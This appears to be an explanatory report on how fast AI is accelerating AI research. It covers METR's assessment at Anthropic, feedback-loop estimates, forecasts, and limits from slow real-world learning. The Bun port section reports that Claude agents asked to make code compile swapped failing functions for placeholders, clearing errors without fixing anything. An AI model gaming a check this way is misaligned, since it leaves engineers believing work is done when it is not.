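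Researchers named computing power as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews, and data in five. Some saw the shortage of computing power as an engineering problem that companies would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. One company researcher expected human time to stop being a constraint once models could reliably judge their own answers. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, whereas academics were more likely to expect major obstacles.

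It is hard to know which group to believe. Company staff see the newest systems first, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies. The sample is small and self-selected from the 182 people Field and colleagues invited, and the counts only show which topics came up. The interviews also predate the much stronger coding agents of 2026.

### Is today's feedback loop too weak?

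Futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving extremely quickly compared with other technologies, but thinks that sharply diminishing returns and the growing cost of each advance will prevent a sudden explosion. He says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

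Naam illustrates his claim with the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own estimate is less pessimistic. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of research effort has produced one doubling of algorithmic efficiency, which adds about 4.5 points to an AI model's ECI score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

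They estimate the actual gain at no more than about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was little evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

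This table repeats their calculation with different speed-ups. A loop strength of 1 is enough to sustain acceleration.

| Research speed-up over those 16 points | Loop strength | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 7.3 times |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| 12 times | about 1 | – |

Naam's range of 5 to 10 corresponds to a speed-up of 1.3 to 1.6 times. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, especially since making people faster doesn't speed up research by the same amount when they also have to wait for chips.

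But the result depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold for AI development as a whole. With the tenfold figure and the fourfold speed-up, the loop strength would be about 1.2, which is above the threshold. With a 1.4-fold speed-up, it would be 0.29 and would have to be about 3.5 times stronger to reach the threshold. The loop may also be weaker than the table suggests. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, each doubling of it may be producing less progress than before.

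The calculation also averages over a period in which AI went from barely helping researchers to writing most of their code. The most recent points on the scale have probably added more than the early ones, and the next few may add more still. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated in its assessment of Anthropic that the company's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they previously would have in two years. Cunningham and Whitfill, in a note for METR, call their calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

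The main weakness in Naam's argument is that he applies it even to fully autonomous AI research, while the data come from research that people still direct. Once AI does all the research, every software improvement enlarges the whole research workforce, and the loop strength becomes the returns to research multiplied by the weight on labour. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate would give a strength of 1.2 if AI researchers could fully replace experiments, but 0.6 if labour and experiments had equal weight in the Cobb-Douglas form. So the loop could be five or ten times too weak today and still become strong enough with full automation, though a shortage of experiments could prevent this.

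### Feedback through chips and money

In a real explosion, the supply of chips could grow, because better AI can help design new chips and earn money that companies can spend on more of them. In a 2026 working paper on innovation networks, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek show how to add up several such feedback loops. For each pair of technologies, they ask how much faster one would improve if the other were 1% better. They combine the answers into a single number that, like the growth exponent, must be above 1 for an explosion to occur.

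Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain an acceleration separately can sustain one together. Suppose (with invented figures) that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.8% and chip progress by 0.4%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip progress by 0.6% and software progress by 0.4%. Neither technology could sustain an acceleration alone, because its effect on its own progress is below 1%. But their combined feedback is about 1.1%, so they would accelerate together.

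Feedback loops that run through chips and the economy are slower and easier to interrupt than those in software alone. Cunningham and colleagues note that at least 20 data centre projects in the United States were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

Tasks only people can do may also weaken the loops as AI labour becomes abundant, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Automating those tasks fast enough could offset this. But if the loops' combined strength is only slightly above the threshold, growth could be explosive in the mathematical sense and still take many decades to transform the economy.

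## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year or two earlier, and that AI was probably the main reason. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning, because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

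### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, hiring and AI use. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

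Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that earlier rate.

The main public measure behind this is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval accounts only for error in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that most of these analyses fitted the data about equally well.

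The estimate also relies on models that the public has never used. With public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, was a single jump and that progress then returned to its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the newer internal models don't fit that story, and that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement.)

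When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is not real. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison misleading. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper.

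METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If 80% of the extra 0.9 in a 1.9-fold speedup comes from AI, then AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. When Mythos Preview appeared, Benjamin Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump might instead be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have made an unusually large, unrepeatable increase in training compute. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration.

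But it thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports this. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April 2026, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This new way of building models could have sped up progress even if AI had done none of the research. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

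The evidence for the 80% figure is mostly secret, so outsiders cannot test it. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks among the things METR saw but could not describe. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. The 80% is still more than a company's own claim, because METR kept control of its conclusions and was free to say where the redactions mattered.

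*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so readers can't tell whether METR examined a shortage of chips for experiments and dismissed it, or saw no sign of one yet. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic researchers reported "signs of life" that this might soon change.

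Public estimates have also lagged behind private ones. Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it wrote that a figure above two seemed plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

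### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI research, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates this speedup at about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

The calculation adds the growth rates of training compute and algorithms to get the overall rate of model improvement. Growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. If they used to supply two-thirds of the total, doubling the total requires their contribution to rise to five-thirds of the old total, which is 2.5 times as much as before. If they used to supply half, their contribution has to triple. Cotra uses a range of two to three, partly because AI may not be responsible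 for the whole acceleration.

Researchers also need chips to run experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas production function with equal weight on labour and experiments. If the supply of experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in algorithmic progress, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring and new chips used to make up for this, but the human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice the former pace. Cotra guesses that after several months at that pace, AI has to increase labour about tenfold, as if each researcher could fit ten days of thinking, reading and typing into every day. This is different from having ten times as many staff.

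The table repeats the first two steps with other assumptions. In the base case, overall progress doubles, algorithms previously supplied two-thirds of it, and labour and experiments have equal weight. Each other row changes one assumption.

| What changes | Gain in labour needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (base case) | 6.3 times |
| Algorithms used to supply half of progress | 9 times |
| Overall progress rises only 1.3 times | 2.1 times |
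| Overall progress rises 3 times | 16 times |
| Experiments have a weight of one quarter | 3.4 times |
| Experiments have a weight of three quarters | 39 times |
| Labour and experiments are complements (σ = 0.5) | no amount is enough |

The most important assumption is how well labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. In the last row, even unlimited labour could only double research effort, but the base case requires 2.5 times as much. So if METR is right about both the doubling and AI's part in it, Anthropic's researchers and experiments probably aren't as strongly complementary as that row assumes. Alternatively, AI may also have reduced the compute that experiments need, for example by speeding up the code they run.

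Cotra's allowance for harder problems is a guess and may be too small. If the returns to research are 1.2, the value Davidson and Houlden used, and algorithms used to improve threefold a year, then after six months at 2.5 times the old pace, the base case would need a gain of about 25 times instead of 6.3.

Cotra notes that tenfold is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Respondents may have been thinking of their hours at a keyboard, whereas Cotra's figure has to cover everything a researcher does.

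Code output gives a lower figure. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), also of METR, put the figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the calculation assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

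The obvious way to measure the speed-up is to randomly allow or forbid AI on each task. METR ran such an experiment in early 2025 and found that AI made experienced open-source programmers about 20% slower. A second trial began that August but failed. METR (2026) reported that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who stayed were probably the ones AI helped least, so the measured speed-up was too low.

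### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has published a lot about how its researchers use AI, but no estimate of how much faster its models are improving. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

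At the start of the year, the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users were each using more than $7,000. Agents worked fewer total hours than people until June, but about three times as many two months later.

Agent hours are a poor guide to the gain in labour, because an agent can do some jobs many times faster than a person but can also spend hours on something useless. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown a lot. The clearest sign that agents had removed a bottleneck was that attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours several teams held to help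 colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than these figures do, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and chips may become a tighter limit. This is compatible with Cotra's calculation, in which a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace of progress.

### Have discoveries sped up in public?

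If AI were making researchers several times as productive, public records might show it too. For *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR had AI agents collect the dates of discoveries in three areas, then looked for a change of slope around January 2026.

Reports of security flaws rose sharply. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six flaws in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. The number of flaws that attackers exploited rose much more slowly, perhaps because many of the new finds were minor or because exploitation comes later.

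Mathematics accelerated somewhat. The number of new combinatorics papers posted each month nearly doubled between January and July, although not every paper contains a discovery. Researchers also used AI to settle three problems from five well-known lists. METR considers this weak evidence of acceleration.

METR found no clear acceleration in the third area, making algorithms more efficient, which is the closest to AI research. It tracked seven long-running records, including the strength of a chess program on fixed hardware and the time needed to train a small language model. AI had contributed to two of them, but the rate of improvement did not clearly change in either.

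METR finds this somewhat puzzling, since AI has set records on many individual optimisation problems. Companies may be spending far more on finding security flaws, or they may be keeping their best algorithms secret. Anthropic also limits how much its public Fable 5 model helps with building frontier models, so outsiders may not get the same benefit as its own staff.

A large gain on one component can also make little difference to the whole. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms, made one important piece of the code that trains the company's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%.

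The public record therefore neither contradicts nor independently supports METR's finding at Anthropic. The acceleration could be real but confined to companies with the best models, the most chips and the most money to spend on running agents.

### How the forecasts have fared

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. In its takeoff forecast, a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027, and AI would then make algorithmic progress about five times as fast. Superintelligence would follow within about another year.

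The AI Futures Project later said that its scenario had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, because METR had not yet published its trial showing a 20% slowdown. The group then moved its forecasts later, but has been moving them earlier again in 2026.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| Around January 2026 | AI worth more to a company than all its human software engineers | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
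| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 (all the forecasters) |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the change in April mainly to faster progress in coding agents. By August the group preferred to extrapolate the speed-up that AI gives software engineers, though their forecast dates hardly moved. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals, so a speed-up of 1.5 times becomes 2, then 3, then 5.

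METR's assessment led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to change their forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They call AI researchers superhuman if a company would rather rely entirely on them than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

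These new forecasts take METR's finding as their starting point, so they don't confirm it. If the true speed-up is nearer 1.3 than 2, much of the reason for revising the forecasts disappears. Other people revised their views too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many sceptics remain.

### Superintelligence within a year?

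Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. As in Solomonoff's model, the rounds of improvement can get shorter so quickly that they all fit into a finite time.

How limited depends on how much progress it takes to double the pace. Suppose Anthropic now makes two "old years" of progress in each calendar year, where an old year is the amount of progress it used to make in a year.

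| What happens to the pace | Progress in the next 12 months | Time until the curve reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| It stays where it is | 2 old years | never |
| It doubles with every two old years of progress | 3.4 old years | 17 months |
| It doubles with every old year of progress | unlimited | 9 months |

(A minimum generation time would prevent the infinity, but the curve could still pass superintelligence on the way up.)

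We can't tell from METR's published figure which row is right, because it's an average over a year. If the pace jumped in October 2025 and then stayed level, nothing has compounded yet. If it has instead compounded smoothly from the old rate since then, it would have to be about five times the old pace by now to average twice the old pace, and the curve would reach infinity in about three months. A current pace of five times the old one seems unlikely, since METR's range of unsurprising figures stops at around three.

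Compounding also has to overcome the growing difficulty of research problems. In the example with returns of 1.2, AI's boost to labour had to quadruple in six months just to keep progress at its new rate, and it would have to grow even faster to double the pace again. Running more agents could provide some of that growth, but it would leave fewer chips for experiments and make the pace depend more on the work that people still do.

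AECI may fail as a measure first, because Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on many of its benchmarks, which makes further gains hard to see. It also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how far progress on them carries over to broader abilities. Models could improve twice as fast on such tasks and still be little better at deciding which experiment to run next, the skill a fully automated researcher would need most.

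The coming months should provide a better test. If progress sped up only once, in late 2025, the scores of new internal models should keep rising in a straight line at the steeper slope. If the acceleration is compounding at close to the rate needed for superintelligence within a year, the line should bend visibly upwards by mid-2027. That bend will be visible only if the benchmarks can still measure the improvement and Anthropic shares the scores outside the company.

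## Must AI learn from slow use in the real world?

Anthropic's scores may be rising twice as fast as before, but they come mostly from tasks with clear answers. Many jobs have no clear answers, and it can take months to find out whether someone did them well. Several writers argue that AI can learn such jobs only by doing them. If so, however fast automated researchers worked, general capability would still be limited by how quickly AI could gain that experience.

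### Methods, products and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between progress in AI methods (such as large language models), the development of products that use those methods, and people's adoption of the products, each of which happens at its own speed. A company can put a product online for everyone in a day, but its users need much longer to change how they work. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around it.

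That example is about adoption, but Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about learning. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But this took more than two decades, because a company can't safely speed up the learning by putting a thousand times as many half-tested cars on the road.

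Narayanan and Kapoor expect most consequential work to resemble driving more than chess. Organisations leave much of what they know unwritten, so an AI might have to learn separately in each one, and privacy rules limit how much it can share between them. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, and societies won't let companies run as many of those as they like.

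They also describe a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during testing it could partly rely on the doctor's own diagnosis. This example only partly supports their argument, because although hospital use exposed the mistake, a careful enough reviewer could have found it in the data beforehand.

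Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because they think both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. So their essay gives little reason to doubt that AI could become extremely good at AI research. It is mainly about how soon the rest of society would feel the effects.

### The Goodhart Singularity

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research won't quickly produce a system that is superhuman at everything. Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. An AI that improved itself in a data centre would have only its own tests as targets, so it might seem to approach superintelligence while mostly getting better at the tests.

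On this argument, AI gets good at what it practises, and for most jobs companies have plenty of writing about the work but no step-by-step record of anyone doing it. Reed's example is that Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it, much as AlphaZero would have struggled if it had trained on chess commentary instead of chess games. Programming is the big exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Learning far more from each example would not help an AI with work for which it has no examples.

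Reed doubts that simulations could replace real-world use. To grade a simulated attempt, the AI has to know what counts as success. Automatic graders are unreliable even in programming, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that these graders accept. Some of the necessary information also doesn't exist yet. For example, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until somebody offers it.

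This last point seems right, and no amount of intelligence fully gets around it. The claim about practice is weaker, and Reed admits that the part about missing data is partly a guess. An AI that has never planned a factory may have practised planning, arithmetic and checking its own work in many other settings. How much that helps depends on how well those skills transfer.

### An explosion through use

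Dwarkesh Patel agrees that AI needs experience on the job, but thinks that experience could drive an explosion. In a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he imagined "a broadly deployed intelligence explosion" once models can keep learning after their initial training. Copies of a model would do different jobs across the economy, and the developer would combine what they learned. Mowshowitz's reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, quotes Patel as saying that this might happen even without further progress in algorithms.

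A million AI copies that pooled their experience would gather about 2,700 years of it in one day. However, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal, but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed. He also expects continual learning to arrive gradually and to take another five to ten years to reach human level.

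Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees with Patel that the problem is a major obstacle, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei has sounded more hopeful. The newsletter Interconnects treats it as a systems problem, which developers can address by giving models better memory and more of the user's information. Patel answers in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* by imagining a queue of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each one tries to play, then leaves notes for the next. Patel argues that however long the queue, no set of notes will let the last student play well at the first attempt. The analogy is persuasive for skills that are hard to put into words, but a lot of office work can be written down.

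If models did learn mainly from use, companies would have a reason to release their best models sooner, even without a law requiring it. Patel points out that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but released it to the public only in June. A developer whose model learned on the job would have lost four months of outside experience by waiting that long.

### Do skills carry over from quick tasks?

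In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an exchange in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra asked Narayanan what would happen if an AI could practise on games, code and other simulations, where data is easy to collect, and then apply what it had learned to messier work. Narayanan agreed that significant transfer would count heavily against his view that AI progress has a speed limit. He added that the consequences of mistakes matter as well as the supply of data. A research report can be useful despite some errors, but a shopping agent that makes mistakes wastes the user's money.

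Patel and Reed both see evidence in AI companies' behavior that models' skills transfer poorly between tasks. The companies pay for practice environments that teach one skill at a time, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. According to Reed, the start-up Mechanize describes each environment as a week's work for one engineer trying to correct a single failure in a leading model. Patel argues that a company confident it would soon automate AI research wouldn't bother to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides.

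A simpler explanation is that AI companies need money for chips now, and customers will pay for AI-made slides. Building practice environments may also stop being slow, since AI already helps build them. So this behaviour shows that transfer isn't yet good enough to sell, but it is weaker evidence of what the companies expect in two years.

Patel also finds it implausible that automated researchers could discover how to learn as people do while lacking a child's basic learning abilities. But inventors don't need the ability they are trying to create. Engineers built aircraft without being able to fly themselves, because they could test whether the aircraft flew.

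Reed would reply that a data centre has no equivalent of a test flight. To tell which of two learning methods is better, researchers need to try both on a varied set of real problems, which evolution had. This is a serious difficulty, but the set doesn't have to include every job. Evolution produced brains that can learn surgery and programming, although neither was among the problems that shaped them. A company could keep certain subjects out of its practice tasks, then measure how quickly each method learned those subjects.

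### Internal use is real use

Cotra counts a company's internal use of AI among the easy sources of experience. It is an especially good source for AI research, because the company's daily work is the job the AI has to learn. Reed concedes in a footnote that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer for coding and some marketing, communications and legal work.

At first, an intelligence explosion may only need AI to be used in AI research. If AI gets better at this research by doing it, the loop can run without hospitals, farms or law firms adopting AI, although it still has to wait for experiments and training runs. Cotra worries that companies will use AI almost exclusively for AI research for a few years, so that the effects on everyone else arrive late and suddenly. AI couldn't replace every worker until the most cautious employers adopted it. But the first drastic consequences could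 come from wherever AI was ready first, and harmful uses wouldn't be held up by regulatory approval.

Narayanan expects AI to affect the rest of the world gradually, over decades, whatever happens inside AI companies. The disagreement is about what a system whose experience came mostly from inside an AI company could do when first given other work. Cotra fears it would pick up new jobs as flexibly as a capable person does. Reed thinks it would be brilliant at research and surprisingly bad at much else.

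Even AI research needs some skills that are slow to measure, such as judging which directions will succeed. An intelligence explosion that relied on quick measurements could therefore make AI systems much more capable and still leave them weak in some skills that the research needs.

### Eleven days for Bun

Bun is a tool for running programs written in JavaScript, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of its main code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. With about 64 copies of Claude working at once, the job took 11 days and cost around $165,000 at public prices.

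The copies could work this fast because computers checked most of what they did. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and none of the result worked. The compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, reported about 16,000 errors, and a copy of Claude could use each report to find a problem. Bun also had a test suite that made more than a million checks. The suite was written in a third language, so it worked equally well on the old and new versions. Willison (2026) also sees this as the reason agents could automate so much of the port. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

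Quick feedback did not stop the agents from pursuing the wrong goal. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the troublesome functions with placeholders, which removed the errors without fixing the functions. Sumner noticed and told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, which solved the problem within hours.

Real use also revealed problems that the tests had missed. Sumner lists 19 bugs that the port introduced, all since fixed. One cut the number of file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, switched to the new version on 17 June, about five weeks after Sumner merged it. As of early July, the new version had not yet had a general release.

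The port also relied on experience that other people had already built up over years. Bun's developers had been working on Bun since 2021, and the old program specified almost exactly what the new one should do. The agents took 11 days, using tests that had taken years to accumulate. For an entirely new kind of product, somebody would first have to find out what to test.

### A hundred patients in Utah

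In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. Sunil (2026) explains in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the app examines photographs of the patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates how severe the acne is. It treats only mild to moderate cases and refers the rest to a doctor.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review in the pilot. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself and doctors review them afterwards. After that, doctors check only a sample.

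These stages are measured in patients, not days, so a popular app could finish the first one in a week. The state's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months from when the app becomes available. Under it, Nolla can change its approved methods or safety protocol only if all the parties sign. During the Bun port, by contrast, an engineer could change Claude's instructions just by editing them.

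The feedback is also different, because when a doctor approves a prescription, the AI learns straight away that the doctor agrees, but not whether the treatment works. Acne creams usually take weeks to show results, and a rare side effect may appear only after thousands of patients have used one. The contract also bars Nolla from passing users' data to other companies, with exceptions such as pharmacies and technical suppliers, so a leading AI developer couldn't simply add these patients' data to a pool of experience like the one Patel imagines.

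However, Utah's reviews may do more to build trust in an AI than to improve it. In an earlier pilot, an AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. According to early results in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, and its mistakes tended to be overcautious. The AI may have been good enough on its first day, in which case the review delayed its use without making it more capable. That would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption better than Reed's account of learning.

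### Which skills would have to wait?

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has to revise its approach to a task 20 times and must see the results of each attempt before the next revision. If each test is automatic and takes an hour, 20 tests take 20 hours. If each test requires checking a patient's skin after eight weeks, they take 160 weeks, or just over three years. More copies of the AI can treat more patients and try several approaches at once, which may reduce the number of revisions but not the eight-week wait for each result.

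Transfer would help by giving the AI a better starting point. An AI that was already nearly competent might need only two revisions, which would take 16 weeks. Old records can help too. If hospitals have already followed thousands of similar patients for years, an AI with access to those records can learn from the results without repeating the wait.

The table compares four skills. The waits are rough judgements.

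| Skill | What shows whether it worked | Wait | What more copies can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a program | Compiler and tests | Seconds to hours | Share out the work |
| Learning how one laboratory works | Corrections from its staff | Hours to weeks | Little, since there is only one laboratory |
| Treating acne | Patients' skin | Weeks | See more cases, but no sooner |
| Running a company | Profits and rivals' responses | Months to years | Run more companies, some of them in competition |

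Slow feedback is therefore a plausible limit on new medical treatments, economic policy and long-term business strategy, where results come late, mistakes do serious harm and past data may not apply. Competition makes the problem worse because, as Narayanan points out, a company needs an edge over its rivals to succeed, and they may be using the same AI.

The need to learn from slow real-world use is a much weaker limit on programming, mathematics and a large part of AI research. And many everyday skills are slow to learn only because the AI has no access to the work. Patel describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on a slide were immune cells. An AI researcher replied that one could easily train a model to do that. Patel argued that nobody wants to build a training programme for every small task in every laboratory. But an AI that could learn from a few corrections might learn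 this task in an afternoon if the laboratory gave it access to the work.

### A test of transfer

Cotra proposed an experiment to Narayanan in which a small team would try to build an agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said success would be "super convincing". He also said he would substantially change his views if AI systems inside AI companies were leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. The uses of AI that the companies have disclosed so far fall short of that, since people still set the direction of research.

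An AI that plans weddings reliably would not by itself prove that skills transfer from other tasks, because its developer might have trained it on weddings. Cotra notes that outsiders can't test transfer without knowing what a model has practised. A developer could test it by training one model only on code, games, simulations and internal work, leaving out a whole line of work such as event planning or insurance claims, and giving another model long experience of the excluded jobs. If the first model became as reliable as the second within a few days of starting those jobs, practice on quick tasks would have been enough for that line of work.

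The developer could repeat the test with each new generation, using different jobs. If models that score higher on quick tasks also learn the excluded jobs faster, slow experience is becoming less of a constraint. If scores keep rising but the learning time stays the same, the models are heading for Reed's Goodhart Singularity.

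## Do safety testing and human review slow AI development today?

Safety testing before a public release delays customers' access more than it delays research. Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos for about four months when the public got access in June 2026, so the wait didn't stop them from using it to help develop its successors. Human review inside the company slows research more directly, because agents often stop until someone answers a question or checks their work.

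### Between training and release

During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can test one while training continues. Their own staff check what the model can do, how it behaves and whether it helps with dangerous requests. Companies rarely publish how long this testing takes.

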